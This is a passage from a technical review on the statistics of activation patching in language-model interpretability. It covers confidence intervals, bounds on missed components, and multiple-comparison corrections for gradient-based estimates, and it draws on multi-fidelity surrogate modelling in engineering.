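For patching, $u_i$ could be the size of the curvature correction, which is the reliability score multiplied by the size of the gradient estimate. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 had an estimate of 0.174, a score of 1.32 and a residual of 0.591. Its predicted error is 0.23, so the scaled interval contains the true effect if $q$ is at least 2.6. To contain the same effect, an unscaled interval would have to extend 0.591 in each direction for every head. Other choices for $u_i$ take less compute, such as the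 squared size of the patch or the error size that Zhang and colleagues learn from earlier prompts. Adding a small constant to $u_i$ prevents division by numbers near zero.

A poor choice of $u_i$ widens the intervals but doesn't affect coverage for a random component. Choosing $u_i$ well should make coverage more even between components with small and large estimates, but this is not guaranteed, and nobody has tested it for patching.

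### Bounds that rely on assumptions about the error

Some bounds need no random sample because they assume a limit on how large the error can be. For example, Zhang and Wang bound the error that remains after a curvature correction, but their bound failed for 18% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2. It was also loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual remaining error in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B. Conformal calibration could fix the coverage by using the bound as $u_i$ and multiplying it by a factor learned from random exact runs.

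If a researcher corrects every component whose reliability score is at least $\tau$, the error in the summed effects is at most $\tau$ times the sum of the absolute estimates for the uncorrected components, plus the sum of the remainder bounds for all components. With a threshold of 0.3 and uncorrected estimates whose absolute values sum to 2, the uncorrected curvature contributes at most 0.6 to the error. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the bound assumes that all the errors have the same sign.

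Engineers have also developed worst-case bounds for multi-fidelity models. In *Worst-Case Learning under a Multi-fidelity Model*, Foucart and Hengartner (2024) start with the set of discrepancies between the low- and high-fidelity models that the researcher considers possible, such as all those smaller than some $\varepsilon$. They then find the prediction with the smallest worst-case error, given the runs so far. The resulting bound is guaranteed to hold if the actual discrepancy is in that set. For patching, $\varepsilon$ is unknown, and multi-fidelity bandit methods require the same limit.

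### Bounding what the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues designed their random-subset runs as a diagnostic to bound the effects of the components that remain after a researcher has patched those with the largest estimates. They set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest and patch $m$ random subsets of the rest, including each component with a fixed probability. If the claim is about an average over prompts, each run also uses a new prompt. Let $d_i$ be the difference in average result between the runs that include component $i$ and those that leave it out, and let $s_i$ be its standard error. The largest value of $|d_i| + t\,s_i$ is an upper bound on every remaining effect, with $t$ about 1.64 for 95% confidence.

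For each component, the method tests the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least $\theta$, and it finds the smallest $\theta$ for which it can reject this hypothesis for every component. The researcher claims that all the effects are below $\theta$ only if every test rejects, so the method needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The noise in $d_i$ comes mainly from the other components in each subset. If effects add up and the prompt is fixed, the standard error is roughly

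$$s_i \approx \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j\ne i}\Delta_j^2}.$$

Suppose 10,000 components remain, each with an effect of size 0.001. With 1,000 runs, a tenth as many as patching every component would take, the standard error is 0.0032. The largest of 10,000 random differences will be around four standard errors, so the final bound is about 0.018. The method removes the top-ranked components first because a single remaining component with an effect of 1 would make the standard error for all the others ten times larger.

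The bound assumes that the effect of patching a subset is close to the sum of the separate effects. Interactions between components bias the differences. Under a simple model, this bias is proportional to the inclusion probability, so smaller subsets reduce it, but each component then appears in fewer runs. At an inclusion probability of 1%, each component appears in only about ten of 1,000 runs, which is a small sample for a test that also assumes roughly normal, unskewed results. Kramár and colleagues found this assumption reasonable on inspection, but suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured runs, as a safer alternative.

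The AtP* paper compares the bounds with true effects in two cases, after AtP* has set aside the top 1,024 components. On a single prompt pair, the diagnostic found the largest false negative reasonably early. On a set of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling with more runs. Both results are encouraging, but two cases can't show how often a 95% bound holds. A bound on an average effect also can't rule out a component that matters a great deal on a few prompts.

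Patching random components one at a time requires no assumption about interactions. If a share $x$ of the unchecked components have large effects, the chance that $n$ random checks find none is about $(1-x)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $x \approx 3/n$, which is called the rule of three. For example, if 300 random checks find no large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the components have one. The researcher has to define "large" before looking at the results.

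In a layer of 14,336 neurons, 1% is still about 140 neurons. Random checks are therefore good for ruling out widespread failure of the gradient estimates, but the subset method is better for finding an isolated false negative, if its assumptions hold.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers rarely stick to a sample size chosen in advance. They look at the results after, say, 100 runs and stop if the answer seems clear, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. If a researcher checks a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, it has about a 19% chance of missing the true value at least once. Some methods allow for repeated checks, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts them to interpretability experiments.

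The researcher first specifies the population of prompts, the population of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, Asiaee uses the share of the clean score that a patch restores in the contrasting run,

$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{contrasting}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{contrasting}}},$$

and replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The target is the average of this score over the two populations.

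Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the average of any bounded score. For a sample size $n$ fixed in advance, the interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on each side of the sample average and fails with probability at most $\delta$. A half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs. To allow for a look after every run, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ at run $n$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These values add up to $\delta$ over all possible $n$, so the chance that any interval in the sequence ever misses is at most 5%. At 2,000 runs the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance.

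**Betting.** Asiaee's second method, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, can take advantage of scores that vary little from prompt to prompt. It works like a game in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the true average is not $m$. The gambler chooses $\lambda$ before seeing each score $Y$, which then multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$. If the average really is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval excludes every $m$ for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars.

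Asiaee applied both methods to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring a 13-head circuit recovered an estimated 97.2% of the clean score. To certify that the true average was at least 90%, the betting method needed 102 runs and the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. The game explains why 102 runs were enough. If every score were 0.972 and the gambler always bet the maximum that Asiaee allows, $\lambda = 0.5$, the money staked against an average of 0.90 would grow by 3.6% per run and reach 20 dollars after 85 runs. In practice the method needs more runs because the bets start at zero and have to grow.

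To certify 95% recovery, the betting method took 357 runs, while the Hoeffding sequence did not succeed within 2,000. Part of the difference arises because the Hoeffding sequence must remain valid when the results are checked repeatedly. With the same sample average and a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 356 runs.

**Sampling where failures seem likely.** The researcher can also change the sampling during the experiment, for instance to focus on interventions that have failed before. Asiaee draws a share $\alpha$ of the interventions from the researcher's preferred distribution and the rest from the original one, then weights each score by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. This keeps the average unbiased, and no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.43 when $\alpha$ is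 0.3.

This flexibility did not reduce the number of runs needed in Asiaee's tests on a small image classifier. To show that a poor simplification of the network fell below 70% fidelity, random sampling took a median of 88 runs, and sampling guided by past failures took 118. To certify that a good simplification exceeded 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 runs and guided sampling took 3,800. Asiaee also suggests guiding sampling with gradient estimates but did not test this. Random sampling is the better default until someone shows that guidance helps.

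Restricting the score to between 0 and 1 can distort the measured effect of a single head, though it matters little for a circuit with nearly full recovery. Suppose patching a head raises recovery by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest. The average effect is 0, but replacing the negative values with 0 raises it to 0.1. Allowing scores from −1 to 1 gives the correct average in this example but doubles the width of the Hoeffding interval.

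The method also doesn't use gradient estimates to reduce the number of exact runs, though it could. Asiaee's procedure for comparing two explanations tracks the average difference between two bounded scores on the same prompts. If one score is the exact effect and the other is the gradient estimate, the average difference is the mean residual. Adding it to the average gradient estimate on all prompts gives the control-variate estimate with a coefficient of 1, with an interval that remains valid when the results are checked repeatedly. Restricting the gradient estimate's range would do no harm, because the residual corrects any error this introduces.

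### Testing thousands of components

Even if every 95% interval is calibrated, about 500 of 10,000 components will have true effects outside their intervals. Testing more components also makes at least one false positive more likely. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the standard calculation for independent tests at the 5% level. If nothing has an effect, 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 tests have a chance above 99%.

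The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, $\delta$, by the number of components, $K$. With Hoeffding's inequality, this increases the required sample size by a factor of $\ln(2K/\delta)/\ln(2/\delta)$, which is 3.5 for 10,000 components at $\delta = 0.05$. The table shows the sample size needed for a half-width of 0.05 when scores lie between 0 and 1, with 95% confidence that every interval is correct. The last column gives the equivalent factor for normal intervals.

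| Components | Exact runs per component | Total exact runs | Increase, Hoeffding | Increase, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1,521 | 76,050 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2.1 million | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 25.8 million | 3.5 | 5.4 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons takes a manageable amount of compute, and most of the total comes from measuring so many components. A researcher can shorten the list with gradient estimates. If they use these to pick 50 components before drawing the sample for exact interventions, they have to correct for only 50 comparisons.

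Normal intervals need fewer runs than Hoeffding intervals when effects vary little, but correcting for 10,000 components makes them less reliable. Each interval may miss the true effect in only five cases per million, so its accuracy depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where the normal approximation is worst. Resampling methods are also less reliable at small error rates. Zhang and colleagues corrected for 360 comparisons using 20,000 bootstrap resamples, which left an average of 1.4 resamples beyond each end of an interval, so the one or two most extreme resamples determined where each end fell.

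A researcher who wants a list of candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives on the list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) proposes this standard for automated searches for model behaviours. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and keeps the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/K$. If 100 of 10,000 components pass at $\alpha = 5\%$, at most about five of them should be false on average. The cut-off is then 0.0005, a hundred times higher than Bonferroni's, and reaching it takes about 40% fewer prompts.

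The procedure's standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, which may not hold for components measured on the same prompts. Asiaee recommends replacing Bonferroni with a version of false-discovery control that also allows repeated looks at the data. In either case, the hypothesis to test is that an effect is smaller than some meaningful threshold. Almost every component has a nonzero effect, so with enough prompts a test against zero would put nearly all of them on the list.

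### Checking coverage

No published work appears to combine gradient estimates with exact patching and report how often its intervals contain the true effects. Zhang and colleagues combine the two but give intervals only for the average reduction in error, not for the effect of any component. On Gemma's indirect-object task, the reduction was 17.4%, with an interval from 14.7% to 20.1%. Erramilli also rescales gradients using exact measurements but judges the result by the variance it explains in new interventions. Kramár and colleagues give a confidence bound without testing how often it holds.

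Asiaee tested the intervals' coverage on the image classifier. In 500 repetitions of each setting, the Hoeffding intervals always contained the true value, so they were wider than necessary. In the most demanding test, Asiaee checked the betting interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Coverage was 99.2%, 96.6% and 93.0% for nominal levels of 99%, 95% and 90%. Asiaee did not repeat the test on GPT-2, and none of the intervals used gradient estimates as a control variate.

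A test for patching would need a model small enough to patch exhaustively:

1. Measure every component on every prompt. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, this takes 144,000 patched runs. Zhang and colleagues needed about 0.009 seconds per run on the much larger Qwen3-8B, and at that speed the whole table would take 22 minutes.
2. Hide the table, and reveal only the cells that the method would have measured. Compute its intervals from those cells and the gradients.
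3. Compare the intervals with the hidden values.
4. Repeat with 1,000 new random samples. This requires no further model runs, and it estimates a coverage near 95% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

The true values are the column means for average effects and the individual cells for single effects. Tests of average effects should include small samples of 10 or 20 prompts, where normal intervals are most likely to fail. For missed components, the test should measure how often the upper bound exceeds the largest effect outside the verified set. Zhang and colleagues could run these tests on the complete tables they already have.

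Researchers should report coverage separately for the components with the largest estimates and those with the largest true effects. With 144 heads, overall coverage of 95% allows about seven misses per prompt. If five of those misses are among the ten most important heads, coverage is 50% for those ten and about 98% for the rest. Researchers should also report the width of the intervals, since intervals can reach perfect coverage by being too wide to be useful. A fair comparison is the width that exact runs alone would give for the same compute.

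Good coverage in a small model may not carry over to a larger one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* warns against assuming that the reliability of gradient estimates generalizes across architectures. Conformal intervals are still valid in any model if the researcher samples at random, and so are Hoeffding and betting intervals if the score is also bounded. Poor gradients widen a conformal interval but don't reduce its coverage. Normal intervals, the AtP* diagnostic and curvature bounds need checking in each new model because they depend on how the errors are distributed or how components interact.

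A researcher can roughly check the error bounds in a large model with 100 fresh exact runs on random pairs of component and prompt. A calibrated 95% procedure for single effects will miss about five of the 100 effects, and it will miss ten or more only 3% of the time. If the true miss rate were 18%, as it was for the curvature bound in GPT-2, there would be ten or more misses about 99% of the time. Checking the top-ranked components takes another 100 runs, because a random sample will contain hardly any of them.

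## When cheap models help and mislead in engineering and physics

Researchers have only begun to combine gradient estimates with exact patching, but engineers have combined fast, approximate simulations with slower, more accurate ones since the late 1980s. *Review of multi-fidelity models* (Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 157 papers and found time savings of up to 90%. The savings varied greatly from problem to problem, and many papers gave too little information to calculate them. Engineers are also less likely to publish failures, so 90% is probably closer to the best case than the typical one.

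A poor cheap model mostly wastes compute when an engineer uses it to help estimate an average. When the engineer uses it to help predict results for settings nobody has simulated, or to search for the best design, it can make the answer worse than ignoring the model would.

### Estimating averages

A control variate leaves an average unbiased however bad the cheap model is, and a bad model can only increase the standard error by a limited amount. In the earlier example with 1,000 components and 200,000 forward passes, the best split for a correlation of 0.9 measures 177 prompts exactly instead of 200. If the true correlation were zero, the fitted coefficient would also be close to zero, and the standard error would be about 6% larger than with exact runs alone.

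Engineers use a method closely related to attribution patching, with a Taylor expansion as the control variate. Suppose a simulator has many uncertain inputs and an engineer wants its average output. One backward computation gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input, and a linear expansion around the average inputs then predicts the output for any other inputs. The average of these predictions is the output at the average inputs, so the engineer doesn't need to evaluate the expansion on extra samples to estimate it.

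The function $q(x) = e^x$ shows how well this works as curvature grows. If $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared correlation between $q$ and its expansion is

$$r^2_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{e^{\sigma^2}-1}, \qquad r^2_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^4/2}{e^{\sigma^2}-1}.$$

The table compares using the linear expansion on its own with using each expansion as a control variate.

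| Input spread $\sigma$ | Error in the average, linear expansion alone | Variance left, linear control variate | Variance left, quadratic control variate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12% | 12% | 1% |
| 1 | −39% | 42% | 13% |
| 2 | −86% | 93% | 78% |

In the last row, the linear expansion alone gives an average of 1, while the true value is 7.39. As a control variate, the same expansion does no harm but removes only 7% of the variance. Patching has an advantage here because each prompt gets its own expansion, so the error depends on the size of the patch and not on how much the prompts differ.

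The two models need to be correlated in the quantity that the engineer is averaging. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain this for estimates of how often a system fails, where the models need to predict failure in the same cases. Suppose their outputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and failure means exceeding a threshold that each model's output exceeds 1% of the time. The correlation between the pass-or-fail results is then only about 0.54, so the largest possible reduction in variance drops from 81% to 29%. A researcher estimating the share of prompts on which a head has a very large effect would face the same drop.

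Sensitivity analysis, which ranks a simulator's inputs by how much of the output's variance each accounts for, falls in between. It relies on averages of squared deviations. With the same normal outputs, the squared deviations have a correlation of 0.81, which limits the reduction to 66%.

**Finding rare cases.** For rare failures, Chaudhuri and Willcox describe using the cheap model for importance sampling. The engineer runs the cheap model on many cases to find where failures seem likely, concentrates the expensive runs there, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If failures occur 1% of the time, 1,000 random runs estimate their frequency with a relative error of about 31%. If the cheap model correctly narrows the search to a tenth of the cases, the same number of runs gives an error of about 9%.

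Here a poor cheap model can cause bias if the engineer trusts it completely, because the sample will never include a kind of failure that the model misses. Every case needs some chance of selection, as when choosing prompts by their gradient estimates.

*Multiscale modeling, discretization, and algorithms* (2016), a survey of computation in biomechanics, states that a cheap model needs only a statistical relationship with the expensive one, and that about 100 expensive runs are then enough in practice. That figure is a rule of thumb, since the number needed must depend on how much the output varies and how precise the answer has to be. The claim about the relationship applies more generally, even when the two outputs are uncorrelated. For example, if a cheap output is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1 and the expensive output is its square, their correlation is zero, but the cheap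 output determines the expensive one. Squaring the cheap output would make it a perfect control variate.

### Surrogates that cheap data made worse

A surrogate is a fitted model that predicts a slow simulator's output for settings nobody has run. In *Some considerations regarding the use of multi-fidelity Kriging*, Toal (2015) tested when adding runs from a fast simulator makes a surrogate more accurate. Toal compared kriging, which interpolates between runs of the slow simulator alone, with co-kriging, which scales a model of the fast simulator and adds a fitted model of the remaining difference.

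Toal compared kriging and co-kriging on four standard test functions with 2 to 10 variables, and made cheap versions of each function by distorting it to varying degrees. Both methods got the same budget. For a function of $d$ variables, kriging had $5d$ expensive runs, while co-kriging had $4d$ and used the rest of its budget for cheap runs. With two variables, and each cheap run counted as a fifteenth of an expensive one, kriging had 10 expensive runs and co-kriging had 8 expensive runs and 30 cheap ones.

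When low-fidelity data were plentiful, co-kriging beat kriging only if the squared correlation between the low- and high-fidelity versions exceeded about 0.8 on one function, 0.72 on another and 0.5 on the other two. Extra high-fidelity runs made both surrogates more accurate but barely changed these thresholds. If a low-fidelity run took half as much computation as a high-fidelity one, the squared correlation had to be about 0.9 or higher. The size of the low-fidelity function's error mattered much less. Co-kriging still did considerably better than kriging with one low-fidelity version that had the right shape but a badly wrong scale.

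The harm comes partly from the scale factor. If the cheap function is unrelated to the expensive one, this factor should be zero, so that the cheap data don't affect the surrogate. But co-kriging sets the factor to the value that makes the observed data most likely under its assumptions, and Toal found that with few runs this value was often far from zero and varied a lot between samples. For two unrelated functions with equal variance, a factor of 1 gives the discrepancy twice the variance of the expensive function, and a factor of 2 gives it five times, which makes the discrepancy harder to model than the expensive function itself.

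More low-fidelity data can even reduce accuracy. On the three-variable function with a poorly correlated low-fidelity version, extra low-fidelity runs greatly improved the model of that version but made the combined surrogate less accurate. A control variate is safer because its coefficient comes directly from the measured covariance, which is close to zero for unrelated models.

Toal recommends co-kriging only when all of these conditions hold:

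- The squared correlation is above 0.9, which means a correlation above 0.95.
- Cheap runs take between 10% and 80% of the budget.
- There are clearly more cheap runs than expensive ones. The formula requires about 1.9 cheap runs per expensive run if they cost a tenth as much, and 2.8 if they cost half as much.

Toal then tested these rules on three engineering problems. The table gives the squared correlation between the low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulations, then between each surrogate's predictions and the high-fidelity results. The engine problem has three values because Toal repeated it with three samples.

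| Problem | Cheap against expensive | Expensive runs only | Combined surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fuel consumption | 0.97 | 0.82, 0.76, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Compressor efficiency | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Wing drag, cheap data from Mach 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Wing drag, cheap data from Mach 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The engine problem shows how much fast simulations can add when full ones are very scarce. A full simulation took about six days and a fast one took a thirtieth of that, so the combined surrogate was built with 30 fast runs in place of one of the five full runs.

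In the wing problem, the expensive output was a weighted average of drag at three speeds, and the cheap output was the drag at one of them. Both combined surrogates used 100 expensive runs and 250 cheap ones, while kriging used 150 expensive runs and no cheap ones. When the cheap output used the wrong speed, the typical error was 16 times that of kriging, even though the cheap data came from the same solver and described the same wings.

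The thresholds are rough. The compressor problem benefited even though its correlation fell below the threshold. Toal also reports that the wing surrogate beat kriging once low-fidelity runs took 10% of the budget, but at 20% its typical error was about 19% larger than kriging's. Differences of this size may just reflect which designs were sampled.

### Local accuracy

Toal calculated the test functions' correlations from large samples that an engineer wouldn't have. Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2024), in *Characterising Harmful Data Sources When Constructing Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Models*, asked whether the few runs used to build a surrogate can also show whether the cheap data will help. They assembled 321 pairs of functions, including nine from a simulator of a solar power plant, and varied the number of runs. In many of the pairs, the cheap function is accurate in some regions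 and poor in others, which is rare in older benchmarks.

After removing near-duplicates, they had 6,500 test problems. They trained each type of surrogate 40 times per problem and counted a type as a good choice if it was at least about as accurate as the other, so both could be good choices on the same problem.

| Rule for choosing a surrogate | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Always use expensive runs only | 61.0% |
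| Always combine | 61.8% |
| Combine if the overall squared correlation is at least 0.7 | 75.0% |
| Use local correlation, amount of data and simplicity of the difference | 81.4% |

The last rule works in three steps:

1. Ignore the cheap data if there are at least 18 expensive runs per variable, if there are as many expensive runs as cheap ones, or if the local squared correlation reaches 0.4 at no more than 70% of the sampled points.
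2. Otherwise, combine if the local squared correlation reaches 0.95 at half the points or more, or if a linear model explains at least 40% of the variance in the difference between the two functions.
3. In the remaining cases, combine only if there are at most five expensive runs per variable.

The first step was right 88% of the time and the second 82%. Based on the totals, the third step, which handles low-compute functions of medium quality, was right about 71% of the time.

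Local correlation is more useful than a single overall figure because one bad region can lower the overall correlation of a low-fidelity function that is accurate elsewhere, and co-kriging can still use the accurate regions. Andrés-Thió and colleagues also found that properties of the low-fidelity function alone, such as its ruggedness, were almost useless for predicting which surrogate would perform best, so an engineer has to compare the function with high-fidelity runs.

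Local correlation may explain only part of the improvement from 75.0% to 81.4%, because the better rule also uses the amount of data and the simplicity of the difference. Andrés-Thió and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds using the same problems they tested it on. Their neighbourhoods are very wide in problems with many variables. With ten variables, the radius is 85% of the diagonal of the box of possible inputs, while two random points are typically about 40% of the diagonal apart. Nearly every run therefore counts as a neighbour, though closer ones get more weight. Smaller neighbourhoods would contain too few runs to give a useful correlation.

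The amount of high-fidelity data matters whatever the quality of the low-fidelity source. With 18 to 20 high-fidelity runs per variable, ignoring the low-fidelity data was a good choice on 95% of problems. Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, in *Issues in Deciding Whether to Use Multifidelity Surrogates*, likewise say that the case for combining the two sources is clearest when the budget allows only a few high-fidelity runs, and less clear when there may be enough runs to build an accurate surrogate without low-fidelity data.

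For patching, the natural neighbourhoods are groups of similar components. Jafari and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, attribution patching tracked exact effects closely for attention outputs but poorly for MLP outputs, so a single measure of agreement for the whole model would not describe either group accurately.

### Searching for the best design

A high overall correlation can also hide a failure exactly where a designer is looking. Tilting a wing further into the wind increases its lift until the wing stalls, and then lift falls sharply. Linear aerodynamic theory predicts the rise but not the stall. A simplified version has a tilt $x$ between 0 and 1, a cheap prediction $g(x) = x$, and a true lift of

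$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \le 0.95 \\ 0.95 - 11\,(x - 0.95) & x > 0.95. \end{cases}$$

Over all tilts, the correlation between $g$ and $f$ is 0.965, and its square, 0.93, passes Toal's threshold. The cheap model estimates the average lift very well, giving 0.500 against a true 0.485. Using it as a control variate would correct that small bias and leave only 7% of the variance.

The cheap model does badly at finding the best tilt. It predicts the most lift at $x = 1$, where the true lift is 0.40, less than half of the 0.95 available at the best tilt. Twenty expensive runs at random tilts have a 36% chance of including none beyond the stall, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A single expensive run at the predicted best tilt would expose the error, but verifying a prediction this way would not find a peak that the cheap model missed.

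The local correlation used by Andrés-Thió and colleagues could also miss this failure, because it is squared. Beyond the stall, lift falls linearly while the predicted lift rises linearly, so the correlation is −1 and its square is 1, a perfect score. Anyone using this test to look for the best design should also check the correlation's sign.

Gradient estimates can follow a similar pattern. For Pythia-410M on factual prompts, they were accurate for most heads but poor for the five with the largest effects.

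**Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation** chooses which model to run as well as which design to test. The engineer fits a surrogate to all the runs so far and uses it to calculate the expected benefit of running each design on each model. The engineer then divides each benefit by the resources the run would use, makes the run with the highest ratio, refits the surrogate, and repeats. The search uses low-fidelity runs to explore the range of designs and high-fidelity runs to answer the questions that remain.

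The expected benefit of a cheap run depends on what the surrogate has learned about how the two models relate. In the wing example, every expensive run below $x = 0.95$ matches the cheap model exactly, so the surrogate will overestimate the value of cheap runs at high tilts until an expensive run lands beyond the stall. The engineer can limit this risk by reserving some of the budget for expensive runs at the current best design, so that the search can't end with a design that only the cheap model has tested.

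Two of Toal's engineering problems show that combining fast and full simulations can improve a design search. In the compressor study, a fast run took a third as much computation as a full one, and using both improved efficiency by 2.34%, compared with 1.79% for full runs only. On the wing, with a budget equal to 60 full runs, drag improved by 10.4% to 15.7% with fast runs and by 0% to 10.4% without them. In both problems, the fast results had a squared correlation of at least 0.85 with the full ones. Toal expects a poorly correlated fast model to remain a handicap throughout a search, because adding more runs didn't remove the disadvantage on the test functions.

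Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that a surrogate used in a search doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. To estimate how often a system fails, for example, it only has to be accurate near the boundary between safe and failed cases. The surrogate may be enough to classify most cases, so that only those in a narrow band near the boundary need the full model. Similarly, finding the ten most important components in a network requires precise estimates mainly for components ranked near tenth.

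Quick measurements can mislead in laboratories as well as in simulations. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an automated laboratory that predicts the tensile strength of printed metal from a quick hardness test. Hardness and strength usually rise together within a family of alloys. But the hardness test can't detect hidden pores that cause a part to break, however many times the laboratory repeats it. Hur and Lee would run the slow test whenever the predicted uncertainty is high. They have not yet tested this remedy, and it would fail if the surrogate model's uncertainty were low because its training data included no porous samples.

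### More flexible corrections

Co-kriging uses one scale factor for all inputs, which severely limits it when the relationship between the models is curved. Newer methods treat the cheap model's prediction as an extra input and learn a general function of it. *On kernel functions for bi-fidelity Gaussian process regressions* (2023) notes that some of these methods can use a cheap model that has a low overall correlation with the more accurate model, if their relationship varies regularly across the inputs.

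Rex, Qian and Peterson (2026), in *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data*, extend the idea to several fast, approximate models at once. They train a surrogate on each in turn and add all the predictions to the inputs of the final surrogate. On problems from chemical kinetics and aerospace propulsion, their method was more accurate than existing ones and took less computation. The equivalent for patching would be to give a surrogate the attribution-patching estimate, the relevance-patching estimate and the size of the patch, and train it to predict the exact effect from all three.

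With too few high-fidelity runs, these more flexible models can overfit and give wrong predictions with high confidence. For example, a flexible surrogate could learn to correct the overly small gradient estimates for saturated attention heads, but only if the exact runs include enough of those heads.

Very simple corrections have also worked. Electrical impedance tomography reconstructs the inside of a body from voltages on its surface, which requires many simulation runs. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes a method that runs a coarse and a detailed simulation on the same examples and calculates the mean and covariance of their differences. Researchers then use only the coarse simulation, shift its output by the mean difference, and widen the uncertainty to match the covariance. This reduced the bias in the reconstructed images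 and allowed coarser grids.

The method resembles adding a shared shift to gradient estimates and reporting an interval around the result. Smyl warns that it may be inadequate when the error depends strongly on the input or is far from normally distributed. The errors in gradient estimates have both properties, which is another reason to use a median for the shift and conformal intervals for the uncertainty.

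**Whole fields of outputs.** Many simulators produce a field, such as the pressure at thousands of points on a wing. *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (Brunel, Balesdent and colleagues, 2024) compared more than a dozen surrogates for such fields on fluid-flow and airfoil problems. Most surrogates that combined runs from a fast simulator and a slow, accurate one beat the versions that used only the slow one, but none was best on every problem. The best choice depended on the correlation between the simulators, the number of training runs, and how sharply the difference between the two simulators' fields varied from place to place.

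These surrogates first compress the field. Principal component analysis, for example, finds a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce most of the fields in the training data, so the surrogate only has to predict the weights. When compute-heavy runs are scarce, an engineer can find the patterns from runs that take less compute, assuming the fields from the compute-heavy runs contain the same patterns.

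A researcher could treat the effects of all the components on a prompt as a field and find patterns in the gradient estimates from many prompts. If 20 patterns were enough to describe the effects on a new prompt, 20 well-chosen exact runs could in principle determine how much each pattern contributes. But this method fails for the components that most need correcting. If a component's gradient estimate is near zero on every prompt, the component is almost absent from every pattern, so its predicted effect stays near zero too.

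### Which conditions gradient estimates meet

The same few conditions recur across these studies. The table sets them against what researchers have measured for gradient estimates.

| Condition | Finding in engineering | Evidence for gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Squared correlation above 0.9 for surrogates, with lower values still useful for averages | Many measurements across components, few across prompts |
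| Cost ratio | Many more cheap runs than expensive ones | Well measured and very favourable |
| Accuracy where it matters | Local correlation helps to predict harm | Large errors on some of the most important heads |
| Simple discrepancy | A linear model of the difference explains at least 40% of its variance | Shared signs within some layers, but little known about other patterns |
| Enough expensive data to detect failure | Depends on the size of the region where the cheap model fails | Exhaustive measurements for a few models and tasks |

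Correlations across components are the relevant ones for a surrogate that predicts unmeasured components. Squaring the published figures shows how widely they range.

| Gradient estimates | Squared correlation with exact effects |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang | Above 0.99 |
| Attention outputs in GPT-2 small, Jafari and colleagues | 0.96 |
| Connections in a small documentation model, Syed and colleagues | 0.27 |
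| MLP outputs in GPT-2 small, Jafari and colleagues | 0.04 |

Only the first two would pass Toal's test, but its threshold is probably too strict for patching. Toal's experiments compared against a kriging surrogate built only from high-fidelity runs, which was often good because similar designs behave similarly. Nobody has found a comparable measure of similarity between neural network components. Without one, a surrogate built only from exact interventions can do little better than predict the same average effect for every unmeasured component. A gradient estimate with a squared correlation of 0.27 would improve on that prediction once a regression had fitted its scale and intercept.

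The more serious risk in patching is that a correction makes the gradient estimates worse, as some corrections tested by Zhang and colleagues did. The linear test that Andrés-Thió and colleagues used could help researchers judge beforehand whether the residuals are predictable enough to correct. A researcher could regress the residuals of 64 pilot neurons on a few features, such as the sizes of the patch and the gradient estimate, and check on separate neurons how much variance the regression explains.

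Toal's budget rule transfers no better than the correlation threshold. It recommends using at least 10% of the compute on the approximate model, because a surrogate needs enough of those runs to learn the approximate function. For a layer of 14,336 neurons and 256 exact runs, the gradients take only about 1.5% of the compute, but one gradient computation already gives an estimate for every neuron, or 56 estimates for each exact run.

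For averages over prompts, the main quantity still to be measured is how closely each component's gradient estimates correlate with its exact effects across prompts. Measuring this carries little risk, since a low correlation would only waste some compute. For surrogates and rankings, a researcher needs to know in advance where the estimates fail, and a small random sample of exact runs can easily miss isolated failures.

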